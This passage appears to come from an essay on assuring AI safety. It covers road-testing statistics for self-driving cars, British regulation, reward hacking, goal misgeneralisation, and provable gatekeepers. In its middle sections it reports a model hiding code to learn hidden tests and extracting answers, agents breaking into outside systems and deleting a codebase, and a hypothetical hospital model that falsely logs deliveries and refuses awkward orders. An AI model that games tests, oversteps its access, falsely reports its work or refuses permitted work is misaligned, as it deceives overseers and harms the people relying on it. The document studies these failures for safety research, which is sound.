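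e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Putting that rate into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure in a much-cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. British roads have fewer deaths per mile, so showing that a car is as safe as British drivers would take longer. At half the American rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles.

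A large fleet can cover such distances. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel by January 2025. Its researchers reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide useful evidence sooner. But at the American death rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, and would more likely than not cause none. Driving 56.7 million miles without a death would therefore not show that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

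Mileage data also comes too late for a regulator who must decide whether to allow the cars on the road. By the time a fleet has covered 275 million miles, its makers will have changed the software many times, so much of the record will apply to versions no longer in use.

### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The formula ignores everything engineers learn before a car reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a cautious way to include this knowledge. The researchers, from Heriot-Watt and City, University of London, extended an approach that some of them had helped develop for conventional safety-critical systems, such as those that protect nuclear plants.

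In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. But nobody can justify such detailed starting probabilities for a new car, and when there are few or no deaths to learn from, arbitrary details in them can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver". The method then considers every set of starting probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

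With no deaths, the worst case is simple. The 90% belief sits at exactly one hundredth of the human rate. The remaining 10% sits just above the human rate, where the car is unacceptable but by so little that its clean record is as misleading as possible. The odds in the car's favour therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. If p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it, the number of miles needed is given by:

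9 × e^((p − ε)n) = 19

The answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, and one who starts 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but the comparison shows how much the required mileage depends on the assessor's initial belief.

The 90% belief then needs justification, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from a simple backup system, with no machine learning, that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify such a system by conventional methods, so proofs of the kind that Liverpool and Oxford produce would reduce the road miles needed for testing. In their longer paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose checking the belief against how many similar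 systems that engineers had proved free of safety faults turned out to be so. That is the right test, but a 90% belief in a hundredfold improvement is a bold starting point, and self-driving cars have little history of this kind to check it against.

Deaths greatly change the mileage required. To show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative method 79 billion. The belief that the car is at least a hundred times safer allows for a car that almost never kills anyone, and the conservative method assumes that a good car would be like this. Each death is therefore very strong evidence that the car is not a good one. The assessor also sets a floor, the lowest rate that any car could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues put at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. The floor has little effect on the required mileage until someone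 dies, when its effect becomes large. For a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death so far, they calculate 3.9 billion miles. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives 2.2 billion.

The 2020 paper also covers new software and new cities. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the old version and has only a comparison to support the new one. Believing that a new version is probably no worse is weak evidence about something as rare as a fatal crash, which is inconvenient for companies that update their software every few weeks.

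Companies may prefer to cite how rarely their test drivers have to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue against using this as evidence of safety, partly because a driver who has come to trust the car may fail to take over when necessary.

The method is most practical where failures matter less. If a slow vehicle on a farm or industrial site is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90% sure that it fails no more than once in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the RAND method.

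### What British law requires

The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains how the Act will work in Great Britain. A vehicle must first meet technical standards, then obtain authorisation by showing that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A regulator will then monitor its safety data and can enforce the rules, and independent investigators will look into incidents.

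The transport secretary will use a statement of safety principles to decide what counts as safe. Under the Act, the principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The June 2026 draft requires only that the vehicles' safety be "equivalent to" that of these drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies that the standard is already higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes tired and drunk drivers, and that a stricter rule would delay the benefits.

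The draft describes careful and competent driving as behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. Officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and will first use it to assess applications for commercial pilot schemes. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument. Fisher and colleagues' point about pilots' examinations also applies to driving tests, because examiners don't check whether a candidate would mistake a red light for a green one because of a single pixel.

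Academic methods have so far influenced the form of British practice more than its calculations. The government wants to align with a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving that requires manufacturers to provide a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, much as York has long advocated. But the "careful and competent" standard does not specify a death rate, so an assessor has no value for r in the mileage formula or p in the Bayesian one. Statistics have a clearer role after authorisation, because the Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's safety every year. The conservative method would suit that task, especially when a manufacturer releases new software or enters a new city.

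Much of the system is unfinished. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, after the launch of a pilot programme mentioned in Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. The United Nations regulation, if adopted, should come into force in early 2027. The roads minister expects the full British framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

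### When the conclusion comes first

Critics object that an engineer writing a safety case knows the conclusion before starting. The main claim is that the system is safe, the company wants to sell the system, and the engineer's job is to supply the supporting argument.

A British military accident supports the objection. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A recent safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

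Parts of AMLAS leave room for the same habit. Its argument patterns come with the claims already written, and engineers fill in the details. When the data has gaps, the guidance tells them to explain "why this is not problematic for assuring the resultant system", wording that favours finding the gaps acceptable. SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement came from an example in the York guidance, which says that its examples are only for illustration. Borg and colleagues state where they got the number and report checking it empirically, but a busier or less scrupulous team could copy it without doing either.

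Defenders reply that an engineer who wants a convenient conclusion can reach it with any method, and that a safety case at least exposes the reasoning to criticism. The source of SMIRK's 93% is easy to find because the safety case is public and gives the reason for each requirement. AMLAS also guards against wishful thinking, for example through the hidden test data and the rule that verification must be sufficiently independent of development. Some engineers go further and list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, then try to rule out each one. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who know the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

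Defenders of safety cases are right that the alternatives are worse. A checklist can also become paperwork, and VIPER's customers learned that a proof can be oversold. But the defence of safety cases depends on somebody outside the company having the time, expertise and data to challenge the argument, and the power to keep the car off the road if the challenge succeeds. SMIRK's developers published their data and code. A car company will usually treat its own as trade secrets, so in practice the regulator will have to challenge the argument.

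## The alignment view: a general-purpose system has no complete specification

Large language models have no fixed purpose, unlike cars, whose makers and regulators agree on what a car is for even if they disagree about whether it is safe enough. Alignment researchers doubt that anyone can write down in advance everything a model should and should not do.

Even a simple machine is hard to specify completely. The hospital robot could satisfy "never collide" by never leaving its charging point. If the engineer adds "bring every order to the ward within 20 minutes", the robot can satisfy both requirements by tipping the medicines onto the ward floor. If she adds "hand them to a nurse", it can interrupt a nurse who is resuscitating a patient. She could probably finish making such corrections for a machine that carries boxes along one corridor, but alignment researchers think she never could for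 a system that answers the hospital's letters, plans its rotas and writes its software.

### The argument

Their case has three premises:

1. Verification needs a specification of what the system must do and a model of the environment in which it will do it.
2. For open-ended work, nobody can write a complete version of either.
3. Even when people state an objective correctly, training can produce a system that pursues a different goal, which nobody wrote.

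They conclude that the central problem of alignment comes before verification begins.

Verification researchers accept the first premise. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the traditional task as M ⊨ P, meaning "system M satisfies property P". It explains that verifiers often add a description of the environment, E, such as the corridor proof's assumption that nobody runs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a formal methods paper, lists environment modelling and formal specification among the five main challenges of verifying AI, though it proposes a principle for addressing each.

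*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives two reasons to believe the second premise. The first is that a formal specification is in effect a program that decides whether another program is acceptable, and for tasks such as translating or drafting emails, the shortest such program may exceed a million lines, although this is a conjecture. The second is that people want different things and may not know which specification they would prefer themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls disagreement over how AI should behave fundamentally unsolvable, though voting and similar procedures can settle particular disputes in ways that people accept.

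Values also depend on one another and on circumstances, which makes them hard to turn into verifiable requirements, as *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) observes. "Protect patients' privacy", for example, calls for a different answer when a journalist telephones the ward than when an ambulance crew does. Bengio and colleagues add that the same laboratory instructions can serve harmless and harmful experiments, and that a user can split some harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent, so a rule about single answers would miss those tasks.

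AI developers publish documents called "specifications" or "constitutions" for their models. These are useful guides to what a company intends, but they are mostly ordinary prose, and no proof tool can check a network against an instruction to be honest.

The environment is no easier to describe. Some researchers propose supplying both a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a developer of software-testing tools, speaking for himself, objected that this only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough.

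### The boat and the coin

Two old video game experiments show the difference between an objective that people state badly and one they state well but the system fails to learn. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number the designers assign to events in the game.

The boat-racing game CoastRunners provides an example of a badly stated objective. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than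 human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to the small rewards that designers often add along the way to make a task easier to learn. Careless additions can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming or reward hacking.

In the other experiment, the reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and "go right" was apparently easier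 to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

The program still got many of the coins because they often lay in its path. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the coin in 59% of the altered levels and a baseline agent in 56%. The ordinary agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

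More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designers have to know which coincidence to break. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the program earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the program routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

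The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues also trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both.

### When is it safe to maximise a substitute?

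The boat's score was a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse (then at Oxford), Howe and colleagues asked when a program can pursue a proxy without any risk of making the true result worse.

They work with Markov decision processes, as PRISM does. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under strategy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two strategies, π and π′, for which

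J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Suppose the hospital's language model can deal with a late order in two ways. It can chase the order until the ward has it, which is worth 1 to the hospital, or falsely mark it as delivered, which is worth 0. A strategy is then simply a probability p of chasing, and its true value is p. A proxy gives a points for chasing and b for marking, so its expected value is

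pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

If a is greater than b, the proxy rises whenever p does, so it ranks every strategy correctly. If a is less than b, every gain in the proxy is a loss to the hospital. If a equals b, the proxy is constant and gives no guidance. So a proxy that gives any guidance here is either hackable or equivalent to the true reward, meaning it ranks all strategies in the same order.

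With two actions, a proxy only has to rank them correctly to be equivalent. With a third action, asking a porter to look into it, worth 0.6, correct ranking is no longer enough. A proxy that scores chasing, asking and marking at 1, 0.4 and 0 puts the actions in the right order, and only its score for asking is wrong. Yet it gives 0.4 to a strategy that always asks the porter, and 0.5 to one that chases half the orders and falsely marks the rest. Their true values are 0.6 and 0.5, so the proxy ranks the two strategies in the wrong order.

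Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If two reward functions each distinguish between at least some strategies, then either they rank every strategy identically or the pair is hackable. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that rewards depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of strategies contains an "open" subset, meaning that any small change to the probabilities of a strategy in the subset gives another strategy in the subset. The set of all strategies meets this condition, as does the set of strategies within any fixed margin of the best, so ignoring poor strategies doesn't help.

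The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state. If two sets of weights differ by more than scale or a constant added to every strategy's total, some small trade of one action for another will be an improvement under one set but not the other, and an open set of strategies includes some that make that trade.

Safe proxy rewards are easier to find when there are only finitely many strategies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is safe, because no change of plan can raise that reward while lowering the total value. Rewarding it only for the attic is unsafe, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. They claimed that a useful proxy that is imperfect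 but unhackable exists for any finite set of at least two strategies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from Edinburgh and Stanford, identifies a small gap in this claim, which fails when the strategies vary along a single line, as in the two-action case above.

The theorem's definition of "hackable" counts any reversal, however small, so a hackable proxy may do the hospital little harm. If the porter's proxy score were 0.59 instead of 0.4, the pair would still be hackable, but no reversal could leave the hospital worse off by as much as 0.01 per order. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. A program that completely maximised either version of the proxy would always chase the order, which is what the hospital wants. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and they cite experiments in nine settings,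 of which five produced reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a different definition, based on proxies that correlate with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a repaired proxy can be unhackable if one compares only a restricted set of strategies.

The theorem therefore gives the second premise moderate support. It shows that an objective with a few things missing isn't necessarily safe to maximise, but not that maximising it will do harm.

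The environment model has the same weakness. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, over the same large sets of strategies, any model that ranks strategies differently from the real environment must rank some pair the wrong way round. It also bounds the size of the reversal. If each step earns at most 1 and the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.001, a planner that looks about ten steps ahead can misjudge a pair by at most about 0.09 out of a possible total of 10. For a planner that looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is about 9 out of 100. Looking ten times further ahead therefore raises the limit about a hundredfold, which is a problem for proofs about long, open-ended tasks.

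### Cheating on tests in 2026

What people want should be easiest to specify in programming, because many tasks come with automatic tests that serve as a partial specification. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does such work. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculated this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

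METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

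| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Their spread matters more to the alignment argument than their values. The automatic tests accepted work that METR's staff rejected as a solution when they looked at it, so even here the written criterion fell short of what people meant. Some of the cheating also broke rules stated in the task, which better wording alone would not have prevented. That cheating looks more like an example of the third premise, though METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

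METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a later model that showed few such faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Other evidence from real use also supports this view. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation designers now regard reward hacking as a leading concern. They also report that training chatbots to say what users approve of can teach them to pander, which they link to mental health crises and suicide. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

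This kind of cheating can also occur in formal proof. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) describes "formal proof cheating", in which an AI system meets the formal criteria by altering the axioms or definitions. Milner's design for LCF prevents a program from presenting an invalid inference as a theorem, but it can't check whether "delivered" still means what the hospital thought it meant.

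### Partial specifications

Verification researchers can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. Nobody has a complete specification of good driving, but the requirement "never hit a pedestrian" rules out a great deal of harm. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, takes this approach. It suggests that specifying what a perception network should do may be impossible, so it states requirements for the whole machine instead. For example, an engineer can require that a robot never touch a person without having to define a person in pixels.

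This objection correctly denies that verification requires a complete specification, which is the form of the first premise that the conclusion needs. The reward-hacking theorem does little to weaken the objection, because it concerns objectives that a program maximises. A proven limit instead rules out some strategies, and more training cannot bring them back as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Skalse and colleagues themselves recommend restricting the possible strategies or limiting optimisation, and they name constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to plain reward maximisation.

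Partial specifications also change what the third premise shows, because a proof about behaviour does not depend on what goal the system has learned. If the requirement is "get the coin in every level", and the levels include some where the coin is not in its training position, a verifier that could handle a network as large as the CoinRun one would find a level in which the network fails, and goal misgeneralisation would be a reason to verify.

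*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests that it may sometimes be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given what it knows, without modelling its real environment. Fisher's group does this with rational agents, but engineers can't yet read a language model's beliefs as reliably as those of such agents.

Harms that nobody has listed remain possible. A system under pressure to produce results will tend to find them, because blocking one effective shortcut makes it more likely to take the next. This is why the hospital's model went from logging early to refusing awkward orders.

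### Aircraft also began with vague needs

One objection to the second premise, that people cannot write the specification, is that exact requirements take time to develop. Engineers working on flight software started with something like "carry the passengers safely" and spent decades turning it into exact statements, often after an accident had exposed a missing one. "Be helpful and do no harm" may be at an earlier stage of the same process.

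*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint that takes the opposite view, contrasts an aircraft's specification, which runs to thousands of pages, with "don't manipulate humans", which it claims can have no complete specification. It offers little proof of this. "Careful and competent driving" sounds just as vague, but British officials are turning it into a list of behaviours that an assessor can look for.

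The aircraft comparison shows that vagueness at the outset does not prove failure. But engineers know what an aircraft is for before they build it, and its purpose stays much the same for 30 years, whereas users give a general-purpose model new tasks every day after its release. The second premise is therefore convincing for the model as a company sells it, but much less convincing for a particular use. For example, a hospital can write a decent specification for a model that it uses only to sort referral letters into 12 categories.

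Even for exact work such as programming, writing the specification is a large part of the labour. *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) says that efforts to verify AI-written code have shown promise but also exposed the limits of existing tools, particularly given the size and complexity of the specifications required.

Many alignment researchers would rather have the system learn what people want than rely on someone to specify it. In one proposal, the assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about a person's goal and infers it from what the person does. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting, for example before tipping medicines on the floor. Bengio and colleagues caution that nobody has settled what a person's true goal is when preferences are incomplete or change under influence, including the system's own influence.

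### Permissions instead of purposes

The most promising reply is to specify what the system may access rather than what it is for. An operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices, is also general-purpose, but its developers can verify it without knowing what programs people will run on it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites seL4, a kernel that has been mathematically checked against a formal specification and gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

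Bengio and colleagues recommend giving AI agents only the access their task requires and confining them to a sandbox, a controlled environment that limits what they can affect. They cite an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. "This agent cannot delete the main copy" is a short, exact requirement that ordinary access controls can enforce. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also a failure of access control, because the model extracted answers that its sandbox should have kept out of reach. Bengio and colleagues say that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave, but they list containment measures among the things formal verification might cover.

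This reply accepts that people can't fully specify a purpose but holds that they can specify limits. It also makes the third premise less alarming, since a well-enforced limit applies regardless of what goal the system has learned. The reply deserves more attention from both fields than it has had.

Its weakness is that useful agents need broad permissions. People already give them control of browsers and computers, often with access to private email, and an agent that may send email can send a cruel or fraudulent one. The hospital model's job requires permission to log deliveries, so no access rule can separate a true entry from a false one. The hospital could accept an entry only after a nurse has scanned the package. That rule is exact and easy to check, but the model could still improve its figures by urging busy nurses to scan packages before the packages arrive.

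## The guarantee view: accept AI only with a checkable proof

Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal to accept an AI system's output only with a checkable proof that it is safe relative to a model of the world. In a hospital, somebody would have to prove before the AI acted that the action was very unlikely to cause harm, given how nurses, porters and packages behave. This is stricter than a rule that a nurse must scan every package, which limits what the AI can enter in a log but not how it treats the nurses.

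David Dalrymple, a software engineer who usually goes by "davidad", set out the proposal with a large group of co-authors in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. The group drew on both fields. Bengio, Russell and Skalse were known for work on alignment, while Abate and Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's developers, came from verification. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model: a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world
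- a safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier: a procedure for proving, in a form that others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model

The paper ranks the options for each part. A weak world model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. A stronger one is a causal model that experts have audited, and the strongest would be one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from judgements a network has learned from human feedback to explicit formulas, and verifiers range from ad hoc tests to formal proofs. A high rank for one part does not make up for a low rank elsewhere. The corridor proof, for example, had a perfect verifier but a poor world model, which assumed that nobody runs.

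### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

The framework relies on proof certificates because it would be impractical for a regulator to repeat the whole search for a proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the most useful kind as a compact mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. Her standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. This number falls at each step until the system comes to rest, like the height of a ball in a bowl.

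Suppose x is how far an electricity grid's frequency is from its normal 50 hertz, in tenths of a hertz. Let y be the imbalance between supply and demand, scaled so that an imbalance of y causes a deviation of y one second later. The controller responds to a deviation by ordering an imbalance half as large in the opposite direction:

next x = y, next y = −x/2

The specification is that the frequency never strays by more than half a hertz, so x must stay between −5 and 5. If x = 1 and y = 3, the deviation triples in the next second, so nobody can prove safety by claiming that deviations always shrink. The following function does the job:

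V(x, y) = x² + 2y²

One second later, V is y² + 2(x/2)², or y² + x²/2, which is exactly half its previous value. V starts at 1 + 18 = 19 and only falls. Since x² is never more than V, the deviation can never exceed √19, or about 4.4, and the frequency always stays within its limits. The same argument works from any starting point where V is at most 25.

Finding V took some thought, but checking it takes one line of algebra. The check also covers a neural controller if a verifier can prove that the imbalance the controller commands is never more than half the size of the deviation, and nobody has to understand how the network computes its output.

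A real grid has far more than two variables, and nobody could guess a suitable V for it. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to act as V and verify that it has the required properties. Abate, Giacobbe and their colleagues published a method for this in 2021. A badly trained certificate fails the check, so users do not need to trust the training.

### One decision at the gatekeeper

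ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed safety limits. Unlike a robot's governor, which compares an action with a list of rules, a gatekeeper needs a proof about the action's consequences.

Suppose a company lets a large neural network trade the energy stored in its batteries. The same batteries cover surges in demand, and if they run empty, a town loses power. In a deliberately crude world model, the battery reserve is a whole number of units. Each minute, it gains one unit with probability 2/3 or loses one to a surge with probability 1/3. The specification requires that after any sale, the probability of the reserve ever reaching zero is at most 1 in 10,000.

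Chance rules out an ordinary Lyapunov function, because a run of surges can make things worse for a while. A supermartingale is a function that may rise on a bad minute but does not rise on average. For a reserve of d units, one such function is:

V(d) = (1/2)^d

The average value of V a minute later is (2/3)(1/2)^(d+1) + (1/3)(1/2)^(d−1), which equals (1/2)^d again, so the average does not rise. V is never negative, and it equals 1 when the batteries are empty. If they emptied with probability p, the average would eventually be at least p. The average cannot exceed its starting value, so p is at most (1/2)^d.

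At five o'clock the reserve is 16 units, prices are high and the network proposes selling six. That would leave ten units and a risk of 1 in 1,024, so the gatekeeper blocks the sale. The network then proposes selling two, which would leave fourteen units and a risk of 1 in 16,384. This is within the limit, so the sale goes ahead. Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which is sensible because no grid is free of risk. Here, doing nothing carries a risk of 1 in 65,536, so the smaller sale adds about 1 in 22,000.

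Over the next 12 minutes, demand surges ten times. Under the model, the chance of so many surges is below 1 in 1,000, so the model is probably wrong. A runtime monitor compares the readings with the model and passes control to a backup controller, a simple program that sells nothing and starts a gas turbine. By then only six units are left, so the backup controller needs its own proof, which must hold for whatever reserve remains when it takes over. Ammann therefore wants the main controller, monitor and backup certified together.

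Small errors in the model are harder to catch. If the true chance of a surge is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the risk after the smaller sale is about 1 in 290, more than 30 times the limit. A monitor would need several hours of readings to tell 0.4 from 1/3 with any confidence, and during that time the certificate's proof would hold for the modelled grid but not for the real one.

### ARIA's original programme

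The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of the idea, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to prove AI systems safe in use. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, describes a "secure production facility" in which the most capable AI would stay contained while people used it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. A power company, for example, would receive a grid controller and its proof, but not the AI that produced them.

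The programme also had a political purpose. ARIA hoped that if gatekeepers proved profitable in industries where mistakes are dangerous, people would come to agree that powerful AI should be used only behind a gatekeeper.

British computer science departments supplied much of the theory. ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, names 22 theory teams. Three are at Oxford, and Edinburgh, York, Birmingham, Manchester and Bristol have one each. Another spans Heriot-Watt, Southampton and Strathclyde. Imperial and Liverpool lead none, despite their work on verifying networks and robots. Some projects extend familiar work. For example, Mirco Giacobbe's team at Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates for requirements written in temporal logic, Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford works on certifying AI agents, and Radu Calinescu's team at York is building a general framework for modelling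 and verifying systems that involve chance.

Together the teams had to define a common language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. For example, engineers describe a power grid's generators with differential equations, its equipment failures with Markov processes and its switching logic with finite-state machines, and the controller may be a neural network. A proof about the whole grid has to combine all four. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis for most later databases. She favours category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, and at least six of the 22 projects draw on it. The work is a long way from producing a working grid controller, and seven of the projects had closed by the time of ARIA's list.

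ARIA also funded nine teams to look for uses. Oxford led two of them, one on the electricity grid and one applying PRISM to business processes, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). York's self-driving project was another. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then modelled how those chains operate. ARIA says six further teams, from fields such as law, economics and philosophy, examined how specifications could reflect society's values.

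For the machine learning, ARIA planned to give a single British non-profit £18 million to train AI systems to write world models and find proofs. Companies could not host the work directly because ARIA wanted a board whose only duty was to act in the interests of humanity, and universities could not because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The winner had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

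### Why ARIA changed the target

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop it, and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple's main reason was that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the non-profit was meant to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway. Paying a new organisation to spend two years on them would have been poor value, so ARIA moved the money to the mathematical toolkit.

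Two further reasons are more fundamental. ARIA had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but according to its current programme page, events have proved this hypothesis false. The gatekeeper plan depended on it, because a secure facility protects the public only if people cannot get equally powerful AI elsewhere. A proof about one company's grid controller does not stop someone else from using a similar system to attack the grid. Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

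Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. The original plan was for people to prove things about an AI. In Ammann's thesis of May 2026, fleets of AI agents write proofs about software, hardware and control systems, and people check the specifications. ARIA dropped a planned second funding round for physical applications such as grids but let existing projects finish. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

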